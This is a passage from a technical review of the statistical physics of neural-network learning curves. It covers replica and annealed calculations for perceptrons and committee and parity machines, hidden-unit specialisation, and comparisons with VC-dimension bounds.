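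Each value of R determines h through the top equation and then α through the bottom one. As R rises from 0 to 1, α climbs to a maximum of about 1.492 near R = 0.88 and then falls to zero. This maximum is the spinodal, because no imperfect solution exists at larger α. The same construction gave 2.082 at high temperature.

The figure of 1.492 is less well supported than 1.245. Between the two, the imperfect solution has negative entropy, which is impossible because the entropy is the logarithm of a count that is at least one. The poor state that remains there consists of students that make some training errors, and replica symmetry is the wrong assumption for them. *Teacher-student learning for a binary perceptron with quantum fluctuations* (2021) points out that this does not affect the transition itself, because the equilibrium state above 1.245 is the teacher.

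### What the easier average gets wrong

One can avoid most of this work by averaging Z itself and taking the logarithm afterwards. Physicists call this the annealed approximation. It needs only one replica: a student with overlap R fits one example with probability 1 − ε(R), so the annealed entropy per weight is

s(R) + α·ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)

at whichever R makes it largest, where s(R) is the entropy of binary students from the high-temperature calculation. For continuous weights, ½·ln(1−R²) takes its place.

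Because a few atypical training sets dominate the average of Z, the annealed entropy is never lower than the true entropy, and the approximation overestimates how many examples are needed to rule out wrong students. The table compares the two calculations.

| Quantity | Averaging Z (annealed) | Averaging ln Z (replica) |
|---|---|---|
| Binary weights: jump to zero error | α = 1.448 | α = 1.245 |
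| Binary weights: spinodal | α = 1.73 | α = 1.492 |
| Continuous weights: error at large α | 1/α | 0.62/α |
| Binary weights: capacity for random labels | α = 1 | α = 0.833 |
| Continuous weights: capacity for random labels | no limit | α = 2 |

When the student can reproduce the teacher's rule exactly, the annealed curve has the right shape, but its values are off by a modest factor. Seung and colleagues compared their annealed and high-temperature approximations with the replica theory of the perceptron and judged both very good for such rules. The computer simulations in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* matched the approximations quantitatively at high temperature and qualitatively at low temperature.

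The last row of the table shows that the approximation can fail badly without such a teacher. A continuous-weight student fits P random labels with probability 2^−P, so the average volume of successful students is positive at every α, and the annealed calculation gives no capacity limit. Above the true capacity of 2, the average is positive only because of rare training sets. Seung and colleagues found that for rules the student cannot represent, both approximations fail in general to predict the shape of the curve.

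The annealed approximation can only overestimate the threshold, because if the average number of wrong students is close to zero, a typical training set has none. The value 1.448 in the table is therefore also the ratio above which Lyuu and Rivin proved perfect generalisation.

### The constants for continuous weights

For continuous weights, the top equation becomes R = h/(1+h) and the bottom one is unchanged. The solution now moves gradually towards R = 1, and for large α the Gibbs learner's error approaches 0.62/α. With ten examples per weight, the error is about 6 per cent.

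The Bayes-optimal learner classifies each new input by a majority vote of all the students in the version space, which gives the lowest average error possible from the same examples. In a large perceptron, this vote is equivalent to using the average of those students' weight vectors. Before scaling, the average vector has overlap R with the teacher and length √q = √R, so its normalised overlap is √R and its error is arccos(√R)/π. When R is close to 1, this error is smaller than the Gibbs learner's by a factor of √2. *Calculation of the Learning Curve of Bayes Optimal Classification Algorithm* (1991) derived the same limiting factor for noisy examples, under certain assumptions, and showed that a network with a layer of hidden units can approximate the vote.

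In *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020) give the Bayes-optimal error as 0.4417/α. Multiplying this by √2 gives the expected 0.62/α. They also calculated curves for learners used in practice. The maximum-margin learner, which keeps the dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest example, has an error of 0.500/α. A learner that minimises squared error has an error of 0.24/√α, however strongly one penalises large weights. With 100 examples per weight (α = 100), these formulas give errors of 0.44 per cent for the Bayes-optimal learner, 0.5 per cent for maximum margin and 2.4 per cent for least squares. Simulations with 1,000 inputs agreed closely with the predicted curves, and their error bars were barely visible.

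So even when the perceptron, teacher and input distribution are fixed, the exponent of the learning curve depends on the training method. The classifications of the early 1990s mostly concern a Gibbs learner, and they don't necessarily apply to other methods.

### Which learners jump

Seung and colleagues concluded that, in a large network, reducing the error by a fixed amount generally takes a number of examples proportional to the number of weights. The shape of the learning curve on that scale depends on how smooth the network is. If the weights are continuous and the output is smooth, the error eventually falls as an inverse power of α, as in the earlier work of Sompolinsky and colleagues. Other networks can have curves of other shapes, including the jump.

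Whether a perceptron with binary weights has a jump in its learning curve also depends on its output and the temperature. *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* compares two perceptrons with discrete weights. The error of the one that outputs only the sign of its weighted sum jumps to zero at every temperature. The one that outputs the sum itself jumps from poor to good generalisation only at low temperature, and its error then decays exponentially.

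The high-temperature calculation explains the difference. If the output is the sum itself, and the loss is half the squared difference from the teacher's output, the average loss is 1 − R with suitable scaling. The free energy per weight, divided by T, is a·(1−R) − s(R), where a is again α/T. Its only minimum is at R = tanh(a), so the loss falls smoothly as a grows, and for large a it is close to 2e^(−2a). Flipping one weight in a thousand now raises the loss very little, because the loss is proportional to 1 − R. With a sign output, even the first few flips raise the loss sharply, which is why the free energy has a separate minimum at the teacher, where R = 1.

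In the high-temperature limit, one can sort all these cases by writing the entropy s as a function of the error ε. At a minimum of the free energy, a equals the slope of s, that is, the entropy the learner would gain per unit of extra error. Its behaviour near ε = 0 determines the end of the curve:

- With continuous weights, s falls without limit, like the logarithm of ε. The slope is then proportional to 1/ε, and the error falls as 1/a.
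- With binary weights and the sum as output, s falls to zero but its slope still grows without limit, as ½·ln(2/ε). The error decays exponentially.
- With binary weights and a sign output, the slope itself falls to zero. Zero error is therefore a local minimum at every positive a, and the learner reaches it by a jump.

Seung and colleagues proposed a classification of the possible learning curves for realisable rules (those that some student can match exactly) in general. They had tested their approximations on single-layer networks and assumed they would also work for multilayer ones.

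### Rules the student cannot represent

In practice, a network can rarely represent the exact rule behind its data. *Unrealizable Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks* studies a simple version of this problem, in which the teacher and student both have binary weights but the student receives only a fraction g of the teacher's inputs. The teacher's sum over the missing inputs acts like noise on the labels, so even the best student has an error of arccos(√g)/π. This error is 3.2 per cent when 1 per cent of the inputs are hidden and 25 per cent when half are.

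Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, found that a phase transition still occurs when the noise is low, but that it no longer leads to optimal learning. The error of a student whose overlap with the visible part of the teacher is R is arccos(√g·R)/π. For g below 1, this no longer rises steeply as R drops from 1, because the best student already makes mistakes and one wrong weight adds few more. In the high-temperature free energy, the entropy gained by flipping a few weights therefore outweighs the extra error, and the low-error minimum moves slightly away from the best student.

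When 1 per cent of the inputs are hidden from the student, the jump comes at a ≈ 1.90 rather than 1.696, and the error falls from 27 per cent to just above the unavoidable 3.2 per cent. If more than about 7 per cent are hidden, the second valley never forms and this perceptron's learning curve is smooth.

Seung and colleagues found that unrealisable rules can also produce spin-glass phases at low temperature, in which the spin glass is the equilibrium state rather than a metastable one. The teacher of a realisable rule fits every example and eventually stands out from all other students, but when no student fits every example, very many unrelated students can be almost equally good.

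They also found that the generalisation error need not rise with temperature, even though a higher temperature makes the learner more tolerant of training errors. If no student can reproduce the rule exactly, the one with the fewest training errors fits the sample best partly by chance. A little thermal noise lets the learner choose from a much larger group of students that fit almost as well, and these can do better on new examples. *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989) had already examined how thermal noise can improve a perceptron that learns from noisy examples.

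### Other ways to sort the curves

*Four Types of Learning Curves* (Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto, 1992) classifies learning curves by how the error falls when the number of examples, P, is large. In two of the four types, the labels are noiseless and the machine is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same input. In these cases, the error falls as 1/P if only one setting of the parameters is correct, and as 1/P² if the correct settings fill a finite volume.

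Learning a threshold on a line shows where the extra power of 1/P comes from. The nearest examples on either side of the true threshold leave an interval of length about 1/P in which the student's threshold can lie, so the error is of order 1/P. If no input ever falls within a certain gap around the true threshold, any threshold inside the gap has zero error. A random student that fits the data lies outside the gap with probability of order 1/P, and its error is then of order 1/P, so the average error is of order 1/P².

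Amari and colleagues found that when the labels are noisy, the error of a deterministic machine falls only as 1/√P. For a machine whose own answers are partly random, the error falls as 1/P towards a constant above zero.

None of the four types includes a jump, because they describe only the tail of the curve, which starts after any jump is over. *A universal theorem on learning curves* proves a related result for noiseless machines with yes-or-no outputs. Whatever the architecture, the average information gained from one more example falls as d/P, where d is the number of adjustable parameters. The total information gained therefore grows without limit, like d·ln P. Real-valued parameters can hold that much because they have infinitely many digits, but N binary weights hold only N bits, so the law must eventually fail for a binary perceptron.

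Meir and Fontanari (1992), in *Learning from examples in weight-constrained neural networks*, studied single-layer networks with discrete weights. They found three qualitatively different behaviours, depending on the architecture and the source of the examples. Their classification uses the training error as well as the generalisation error, which matters in practice because the training error is observable. They suggested judging whether an architecture suits its task from how the errors change with the size of the training set, and conjectured that the same distinction would matter for multilayer networks.

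| Student and rule | Shape of the curve | Worked out by |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous weights, smooth output | inverse power of α | Seung and colleagues |
| Noiseless labels, one correct setting of the parameters | 1/P | Amari and colleagues |
| Noiseless labels, a finite volume of correct settings | 1/P² | Amari and colleagues |
| Discrete weights, the sum as output, realisable rule | jump at low temperature, then exponential decay | *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* |
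| Discrete weights, sign output, realisable rule | jump to zero error | *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* |
| Binary weights, sign output, rule slightly out of reach | jump to an error above the best possible | Sporre |
| Noisy labels, deterministic machine | 1/√P | Amari and colleagues |
| Noisy labels, machine with random answers | constant plus a term in 1/P | Amari and colleagues |

### A calculation without a proof

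Mathematicians had good reason to distrust the replica method. It derives a formula for whole numbers n and then uses it near n = 0, but a formula that is right at every whole number can still be wrong in between. For example, sin(πn) is zero at every whole number, so adding it to ⟨Z^n⟩ would change none of the values the method calculates. But its slope at n = 0 is π, so it would change the answer. The method also lets N go to infinity before n goes to zero, although the definition requires the opposite order, and the assumption of replica symmetry is a guess.

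The guess had already failed once, in the calculation that gave binary weights the impossible capacity of 4/π. The entropy in that solution was negative, a sign of the error, and Krauth and Mézard corrected the capacity by stopping at the point where the entropy reaches zero. The full treatment of such cases uses replica symmetry breaking, a scheme by the physicist Giorgio Parisi in which different pairs of replicas can have different overlaps. Physicists could check a solution for problems such as negative entropy, and they could compare it with simulations, as Meir and Fontanari did. Neither check proves a solution correct, and a simulation of a small network can't locate a transition precisely.

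The proof in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* does not use replicas. It shows that at α = 2.0821 the probability that any wrong student fits all the examples shrinks roughly as 2^(−√N). The square root comes from the students closest to the teacher. A student that differs from the teacher in a single weight has an error of about 0.64/√N, so the probability that it fits a number of examples proportional to N falls exponentially in √N. The exact position of the transition, and the curve leading up to it, still depended on the replica calculation. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) later proved the replica formulas for the optimal error, both for the smooth curve of continuous weights and for the jump of binary weights.

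## Networks with hidden units learn in stages (1992–2021)

A single threshold unit can only learn rules that divide the input space in two with a plane. Adding a layer of hidden units removes this limit. From about 1990, physicists applied the replica method to two-layer networks that were simple enough to analyse this way, in which training adjusts only the weights into the hidden layer. Each of the K hidden units is a perceptron with output +1 or −1, and a fixed rule combines these outputs. A committee machine outputs the majority vote of the hidden units. A parity machine outputs their product, which is +1 when an even number of them give −1.

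Both machines have a tree version and a fully connected version. In the tree version, each hidden unit has its own N/K inputs, giving N weights in total. In the fully connected version, every hidden unit receives all N inputs, giving KN weights. The sample ratio α is still the number of examples per weight, so it is P/N for the tree and P/(KN) for the fully connected network. The teacher has the same architecture as the student unless stated otherwise.

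These networks have symmetries that the perceptron lacks. Reversing every weight of two hidden units in a parity machine flips the sign of both units' outputs, which leaves their product unchanged. Swapping two hidden units in a fully connected machine also leaves the output unchanged. Several settings of the weights therefore compute the same function, and a good student has to settle near one of them.

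### The parity machine learns nothing at first

In 1992 Hansel, Mato and Meunier found that a parity machine with two hidden units can fit all its training examples and still do no better than chance on new ones. It begins to generalise only when α reaches a critical value.

One can see why by asking what a slight resemblance to the teacher is worth. Suppose every hidden unit of a tree student has overlap R with the matching unit of the teacher. The probability that the two agree, minus the probability that they disagree, is u = (2/π)·arcsin(R), or about 2R/π for small R. The hidden units have separate inputs, so for the product of their signs the same difference is u^K, and the error is

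ε = ½·(1 − u^K).

At R = 0.1, a perceptron (K = 1) has an error of 46.8 per cent. The error is 49.8 per cent with two hidden units and 49.999 per cent with four.

With continuous weights, an overlap of R lowers the entropy per weight by about R²/2 when R is small, whatever the value of K. In a perceptron the gain in accuracy is proportional to R, which exceeds any multiple of R² if R is small enough, so learning starts with the first examples. With two hidden units the gain is also proportional to R², so it exceeds the entropy loss only if there are enough data. In the high-temperature limit, with a = α/T as before, the error stays at exactly 50 per cent up to a = π²/4, about 2.47, and then starts to fall without a jump. With three or more hidden units the gain is of order R³ or smaller, so R = 0 remains a local minimum of the free energy however many examples there are. The student can improve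 only by a jump, which for K = 3 comes at a ≈ 4.55 and takes the error from 50 to 28 per cent.

The sign symmetry explains the missing terms. Reversing one of the student's hidden units changes that unit's overlap from R to −R and flips every output, so the error changes from ε to 1 − ε. The student's advantage over guessing, ½ − ε, therefore changes sign whenever any one of the K overlaps does. Every term in its expansion must contain an odd power of each overlap, so the lowest-order term is the product of all K.

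### Opper separates the number of weights from the VC dimension

For a perceptron without a threshold, the VC dimension equals the number of weights, so a learning curve can't show which of the two matters. Opper (1994) separated them using the tree parity machine, which divides its inputs among K hidden units. As K increases with the number of weights fixed, the machine can produce more labellings and its VC dimension grows without limit. Opper found that generalisation is impossible up to a critical number of examples, which grows with the VC dimension. Once the error has fallen far enough, it no longer depends on K.

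A year later, in *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations*, Monasson and Zecchina explained both results geometrically for large K. To leading order the error is ½ until α reaches log₂K, and for large α it is about 0.62/α. Their explanation uses the internal representation of a training set, which is the list of every hidden unit's sign on every example.

1. Each hidden unit is a perceptron with N/K weights that sees αN examples. By Schläfli's count it can label them in roughly (eαK)^(N/K) ways.
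2. All K units together therefore have about (eαK)^N internal representations. For very large K the logarithm of this number is close to N·ln K.
3. Each training label is consistent with half of the internal representations, so αN labels leave about e^(N(ln K − α·ln 2)) of them.
4. Below α = log₂K this number is exponentially large. The teacher has one of the surviving representations, a random student almost certainly has another, and the overlap between the two is zero.
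5. Above it only the teacher's own representation survives, and the student has to share it.

Each doubling of the number of hidden units, K, therefore delays the start of learning by about one example per weight. The leading formula, log₂K, is accurate only when K is very large. For three hidden units it gives only 1.6, but the number of random labels the machine can store, which has the same leading formula, is about 5 per weight. Monasson and Zecchina also expected that calculating the exact threshold at finite K would require replica symmetry breaking.

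Below the threshold, no algorithm could generalise. Monasson and Zecchina found that, if the teacher is drawn at random, all 2^P possible sequences of labels are equally likely in this regime, to leading order. The labels look like the coin tosses in Gardner's storage problem, and those seen so far give no information about the next one.

The later decay follows from step 5. When a student shares the teacher's internal representation, its hidden units agree with the teacher's on every example. Each hidden unit has in effect learned as a separate perceptron with αK examples per weight, so its error is 0.62/(αK). When such errors are rare, the output is wrong about K times as often as any one hidden unit, so K cancels and the error is 0.62/α, the same as for the simple perceptron.

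The VC dimension therefore gives the right scale for the start of learning in this machine, but it predicts the later error poorly. At α = 100, the calculated error is 0.62 per cent for any number of hidden units that has let learning start by then, whereas an estimate based on d/P would rise with log K at every α. The VC bound still holds, because it only has to lie above the curve.

Even the agreement about the start is specific to the parity machine. Monasson and Zecchina calculated that for a tree committee machine the VC dimension per weight grows as √(ln K), and that the learning curve is smooth at this value. A committee's labels are never as unpredictable as coin tosses, because only a small fraction of the 2^P possible label sequences is at all likely. In *Analytical and Numerical Study of Internal Representations in Multilayer Neural Networks*, the transition calculated for the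 parity machine with binary weights agrees very well with extensive simulations.

### A committee first learns to imitate a perceptron

In a tree committee, even a slight resemblance to the teacher lowers the student's error, because a small bias toward the teacher in each hidden unit shifts the vote. Schwarze and Hertz, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine*, found that the tree behaves much like a perceptron. With continuous weights, its error falls smoothly at every temperature. At zero temperature, the error approaches 1.25/α for many hidden units, twice that of the perceptron. With binary weights, the error drops abruptly to zero. At T = 1 the drop occurs at α = 1.98, and the poorly generalising state stays metastable up to α = 3.56. They simulated nine hidden units with 75 inputs, slowly adding examples in some runs and removing them in others, and the two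 curves formed a hysteresis loop around the transition.

The fully connected committee is different because its hidden units are interchangeable. With few examples, each hidden unit of the student develops the same small overlap with every hidden unit of the teacher. The student's units therefore compute roughly the same function, and when K is large the error plateaus at about 20.6 per cent.

If no student unit favours any teacher unit, the student can learn only the sum of the teacher's K weight vectors, so at best it imitates a perceptron with that sum as its weights. This perceptron adds the weighted sums from the teacher's K hidden units, whereas the teacher adds only the signs of those sums. A normally distributed number and its sign have a correlation of √(2/π), or 0.80, so the perceptron gives a different output from the teacher on a fraction arccos(√(2/π))/π = 0.206 of inputs.

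The sum of the weight vectors contains only N numbers, so a number of examples proportional to N is enough to reach the plateau. To leave it, the student must find K separate vectors, which contain KN numbers in total and require a number of examples proportional to KN. With 1,000 inputs and 20 hidden units, reaching the plateau takes on the order of thousands of examples, and leaving it takes tens of thousands. When plotted against P/N, the learning curve seems to level off permanently while performance is still poor.

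The escape is a first-order transition. At some value of α a second minimum of the free energy appears, in which each student unit is close to one particular teacher unit. Physicists call this specialisation, and say it breaks the permutation symmetry because the student settles into one of the K! ways of pairing the units. At a larger α the specialised minimum becomes the lower one and the equilibrium error drops, to zero with binary weights, or to a small value that then declines as 1/α with continuous weights.

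Schwarze and Hertz derived this curve first with the annealed approximation, then with replicas. The curve kept its shape, but the transitions shifted considerably. The replica calculation, in *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, also showed that the plateau gets lower as the temperature rises, which the annealed approximation had missed. This resembles the benefit of noise when learning rules the student cannot represent. As long as its hidden units act alike, the student is in effect a perceptron learning a rule that no perceptron can represent.

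In both calculations the unspecialised state stays metastable at every α. This committee therefore has no spinodal, unlike the binary perceptron, where even a slow learner reached the teacher beyond that point. The time a noisy learner needs to leave the unspecialised state grows exponentially with the size of the network. In Monte Carlo runs with binary weights, 99 inputs and 5 or 15 hidden units, the student stayed on the plateau at low temperature and followed the predicted drop only at higher temperature.

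Schwarze and Hertz also trained networks with backpropagation, the standard gradient method, which does not produce the Gibbs distribution that their theory assumes. They replaced the thresholds with smooth functions and trained networks of 45 inputs and three hidden units on up to 1,200 examples. The error averaged over 50 runs approached a plateau and then fell quite smoothly to zero. The average was smooth because some runs remained on the plateau while others had specialised, so a gradual average curve is poor evidence against a jump in individual runs.

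### A simulation with up to 32,768 examples

In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues looked for the change of stage in networks closer to those used in practice. Their main example was a network with 108 adjustable parameters. It had eight inputs, eight sigmoidal hidden units and four outputs, which gave the probabilities of four classes. A teacher network of the same design labelled each input by drawing a class at random from its own output probabilities, and the students learned by gradient descent from up to 32,768 examples. Müller and colleagues averaged each curve over 128 to 512 training sets, which took three to five hours on a parallel supercomputer.

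Amari and colleagues had shown that, for large samples, the average loss of such a network should exceed its unavoidable minimum by m/(2P), where m is the number of parameters. With 108 parameters the prediction is 54/P, and the fitted value was 57/P. With 212 parameters the prediction is 106/P, and the fitted value was 104/P.

The change of scaling did appear at small sample sizes. Up to about 400 examples, just under four per parameter, the loss fell in proportion to 1/P with a coefficient of 24 instead of 54, as if the network were using only 48 of its parameters. The loss then fell faster than 1/P until it reached the predicted law at around 3,000 examples. Müller and colleagues attributed the change to the breaking of permutation symmetry.

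The evidence for this explanation is decent but indirect. The overlap between matching student and teacher units, measured after the best pairing, rose from 0.35 at 100 examples to 0.9 at 8,000, with no sudden step at 400. A transition blurred by small network size would look like this, and both the loss and the overlaps changed more steeply in larger networks. But the next term in the large-sample expansion, proportional to 1/P², also produces a decline faster than 1/P, and it fits the data above 500 examples without involving hidden units.

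Most runs started the student at the teacher's weights. With few examples, these students ended up with the same loss as students that started at random, so training had pulled them away from the teacher and into the symmetric state. Random starts led to worse results than teacher starts only when there were many examples. In a binary perceptron, by contrast, the teacher has its own valley at every sample size.

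### The activation function decides between a jump and a bend

Most of these networks used threshold or S-shaped hidden units. Practitioners have since largely moved to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its weighted sum if positive and zero otherwise. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019) compared S-shaped units and ReLUs within the same theory in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks* and found that they specialise in different ways.

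Their network is a fully connected soft committee machine, which adds up the graded outputs of its hidden units without a final vote. The error is half the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's outputs. Student and teacher have the same number of hidden units, the teacher's weight vectors are at right angles to each other, and all weight vectors have a fixed length. The analysis uses the high-temperature limit, so a = α/T again measures the amount of data. Oostwal and colleagues also assumed that all hidden units specialise to the same degree. The table gives their critical values of a.

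| Activation | Hidden units | Specialised state appears | Specialised state favoured | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | continuous |
| Sigmoidal | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | jump |
| Sigmoidal | very many | 61.0 | 69.1 | jump |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | continuous |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | continuous |
| ReLU | very many | 2π ≈ 6.28 | 2π ≈ 6.28 | continuous |

The last column shows that specialisation is sudden in sigmoidal networks with three or more hidden units, but gradual in ReLU networks at every K. The smaller numbers for ReLU don't mean that it needs less data, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale for the activation.

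The reason is again a comparison of powers. Let Δ be the difference between a student unit's overlap with its own teacher unit and its overlap with the others. An unspecialised student can already reproduce the part of the teacher's output that is linear in the inputs, because this depends only on the sum of the weight vectors. Specialisation pays only through the curved part of the activation. For large K and small Δ, the formulas of Oostwal and colleagues reduce to

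- sigmoidal: the error falls by Δ³/(24π),
- ReLU: the error falls by Δ²/(4π),

while the entropy per weight falls by Δ²/2 in both cases. With sigmoidal units the loss of entropy outweighs the gain for small Δ at any a, so the unspecialised state is always a local minimum and the student has to jump. With ReLU the two terms have the same power. They balance at a = 2π, and beyond that Δ grows from zero in proportion to √(a − 2π). The sigmoidal network with two hidden units is an exception because swapping its units turns Δ into −Δ. Its free energy can't contain a Δ³ term, and the transition is continuous.

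The same formulas give the size of the barrier for many sigmoidal units. At a = 69.1 the unspecialised error is 0.0150 and the specialised error is about 0.009. The barrier between the two states is at Δ ≈ 0.43, and its height per weight is 0.028 in units of T. In a large network each hidden unit contributes almost separately to the free energy, so units can cross one at a time, and the barrier for one unit is about 0.028·N. With 1,000 inputs, this multiplies the waiting time by roughly 10^12. More data lowers the barrier per weight approximately as 105/a², so at a = 200 the factor is about 15. The unspecialised state never quite disappears, but a network of moderate size can leave it with enough examples.

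A ReLU network can leave the unspecialised state without crossing a barrier. It then settles into one of two states, one with positive Δ and one with negative Δ. At a = 10 the barrier between them is about 0.075 per weight, higher than the sigmoidal one. The two states have exactly the same error in the limit of many hidden units, and similar errors with ten, because the other hidden units can compensate for one that points the wrong way. A ReLU that points in exactly the opposite direction to its teacher unit outputs max(0, −x), and max(0, x) = max(0, −x) + x. The other units can jointly supply the missing x if each tilts slightly.

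Oostwal and colleagues concluded that delayed learning should be less of a problem for ReLU networks than for sigmoidal ones. They simulated networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units at T = 1, far from the high-temperature limit, and found a wide gap between the competing states for sigmoidal units and a narrow one for ReLU. They started each run with a slight bias towards one of the states, so the simulations show that both states exist and persist for a while, but not how often an unbiased network gets trapped.

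The continuous ReLU transition has since held up outside the high-temperature limit. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used replicas to calculate the critical sample ratio for many hidden units at any temperature:

α = 2πT + (π − 2)/2.

At high temperature this agrees with a = 2π, and at zero temperature it gives 0.57 examples per weight. They assumed replica symmetry and did not test whether the solution is stable against breaking it. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (2025) reports the same plateau followed by a continuous transition for students with fewer or more hidden units than the teacher.

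## Physicists and learning theorists compare their curves (1991–1996)

By 1991 physicists had learning curves for a growing list of particular networks, and learning theorists had upper bounds that applied to all networks. In *Estimating Average-Case Learning Curves Using Bayesian, Statistical Physics and VC Dimension Methods*, Haussler, Kearns and colleagues derived both kinds of result from one quantity, the information in a new label. Like the physicists, they assumed a random target from a known distribution.

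Suppose a fraction p of the version space predicts +1 for the next input. The true label is then +1 with probability p, and it provides −p·log₂p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p) bits of information on average. The Gibbs learner is wrong with probability 2p(1−p), and the majority vote is wrong with probability p or 1−p, whichever is smaller. At p = 0.1, the label provides 0.47 bits on average, the Gibbs learner is wrong 18 per cent of the time, and the majority vote is wrong 10 per cent of the time. For every p, the Gibbs learner's error probability is at most half the average number of bits.

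Over P examples, the labels can supply in total no more bits than the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways the class can label those inputs. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's bound limits that number to about (eP/d)^d. A Gibbs learner that predicts each label before seeing it therefore makes at most ½·d·log₂(eP/d) mistakes on average, or about 4,000 for d = 1,000 and P = 100,000.

A finer argument gives an upper bound on the error at each P separately, which is 2d/P for the Gibbs learner and d/P for the majority vote, for any distribution of inputs and targets. The physicists' values for the continuous-weight perceptron are 0.62d/P and 0.44d/P. For this network, the two theories give curves of the same shape that differ by a factor of two or three.

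With binary weights there are only N bits to learn, so by the same argument the Gibbs learner makes at most N/2 mistakes on average, however many examples it sees. But this bound doesn't determine whether the mistakes stop abruptly or gradually become rarer.

### The worst student in place of a typical one

These averages describe a random member of the version space or a vote among its members, whereas VC bounds cover even the worst member, because a learner that fits the data might pick it.

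Kowalczyk, Szymanski and colleagues, in *Examples of learning curves from a modified VC-formalism*, exactly solved the smallest case, a continuous-weight perceptron with two inputs. Each student is a direction in the plane, and the directions consistent with P examples form an arc around the teacher. The student in this arc furthest from the teacher has an average error of 1.5/(P+1), compared with 0.67/(P+1) for a random student in the arc and 0.5/(P+1) for the majority vote. With 100 examples, these are 1.5, 0.66 and 0.5 per cent. The standard VC estimate for the same problem is about 37 per cent, so considering the worst student instead of a random one explains only a small part of the difference.

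Some of the remaining gap comes from slack in the proofs. Parrondo and Van den Broeck (1993), in *Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds for generalization*, combined several technical improvements into tighter bounds. Engel and Van den Broeck (1993), in *Systems that can learn from examples*, instead used replicas to calculate the bounded quantities themselves for perceptrons with a perceptron teacher and a fixed input distribution. These quantities were the largest difference between training and generalisation error over all students, and the largest generalisation error among students with no training errors. Engel and Fink (1993), in *Statistical-mechanics calculation of Vapnik-Chervonenkis bounds for perceptrons*, did this for continuous and binary weights, and for rules the student can and cannot represent. They found the VC bounds asymptotically tight, up to logarithmic corrections.

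This is a better result for VC theory than one would expect from the 37 per cent, but it applies only when examples are plentiful. For a large perceptron with d = N, the original inequality limits the largest difference to √(8·ln(2eα)/α), which is 0.71 at α = 100 examples per weight and 0.26 at 1,000. With binary weights, one can count the 2^N students, and the limit becomes √(0.35/α), or 0.06 at 100 examples per weight. Both limits fall as 1/√α, apart from the logarithm in the first.

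The calculation also shows why uniform convergence is a poor way to detect a jump. Well above the transition, only the teacher fits all the examples, but the class still contains other students, some with a training error far below their generalisation error. The largest gap between the two errors over the whole class therefore keeps shrinking slowly, even though a learner that fits its data no longer picks any of these students.

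### From the union bound to error shells

In *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, Haussler and colleagues set out to turn the physicists' argument into theorems. They dropped the replica method but kept the annealed approximation, which averages the number of students consistent with the training examples, because that average gives a valid upper bound. Their derivation starts like the basic learning-theory bound for finite classes and departs from it at one step.

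1. Add up the survival probabilities (1−ε)^P of all students whose error exceeds some level. The sum is the average number of such survivors, and the probability that there is at least one can't be larger. This is the union bound.
2. The finite-class bound now treats every student in the sum as if it had the lowest error in the sum. Haussler and colleagues instead sort the students into error shells, each containing all students with the same error. A shell of Q students with error ε contributes Q·(1−ε)^P.
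3. Write Q as e^(N·s(ε)), where s is the entropy per weight, and P as αN. The contribution becomes e^(N·[s(ε) + α·ln(1−ε)]).
4. When N is large, this is practically zero wherever −α·ln(1−ε) is greater than s(ε), and enormous wherever it is smaller. Draw both as curves against ε and find the crossing furthest to the right. Beyond it no student survives, so every learner that fits its data has an error at or below the crossing.

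The last step requires the number of shells to grow more slowly than exponentially with N. If it doesn't, one can merge neighbouring shells and assign every student in a merged shell the lowest error found there.

The exponent in step 3 is the physicists' annealed entropy, written as a function of the error. The physicists looked for the error that maximises it, which approximates the error of a random hypothesis consistent with the data. The largest error at which the entropy reaches zero gives less detail, but it bounds the error of every consistent learner.

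The curve −α·ln(1−ε) is almost a straight line with slope α. It has the same form in every problem with a realisable rule, so only s(ε) depends on the problem. If s is constant, the point where the two curves cross moves smoothly to the left as α grows, and the bound is the familiar hyperbola. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (2017) uses this picture for the continuous-weight perceptron and contrasts it with the hump-shaped entropy of the binary perceptron.

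### The binary-weight perceptron, with numbers

Each shell contains the students with the same number of wrong weights, so the entropy is the one from the high-temperature calculation. In terms of the error, it is

s(ε) = −x·ln x − (1−x)·ln(1−x), where x = sin²(πε/2).

At α = 1.448 the penalty −α·ln(1−ε) just touches the entropy curve near an error of 25 per cent, where both are 0.416. At 10 per cent the penalty is 0.153 and the entropy 0.115, and at 40 per cent they are 0.740 and 0.645. With slightly more data the curves meet only at ε = 0.

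| Examples per weight | Bound from the number of students alone | Bound from error shells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 63% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 43% |
| 1.4 | 39% | 32% |
| 1.448 | 38% | 25%, then 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 0 |

The middle column uses the exact expression 1 − 2^(−1/α). The usual simplified form, 0.69/α, gives a weaker bound of 48 per cent at α = 1.448. Up to about 1.2 examples per weight, information about the shells hardly improves the bound.

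For a network of 1,000 weights, the average number of wrong students that fit all the data is roughly 10^20 after 1,300 examples and about 10^−11 after 1,600. The first average comes almost entirely from a few unusual training sets, since only the teacher fits a typical set of 1,300 examples.

The bound based only on the number of students does eventually imply perfect learning. A single wrong weight gives the smallest possible nonzero error, about 0.64/√N, so once the bound falls below that value, the error must be zero. Because the bound falls as N/P, this takes on the order of N^(3/2) examples. With 1,000 weights, that is about 34,000 examples, compared with 1,448 from the shells.

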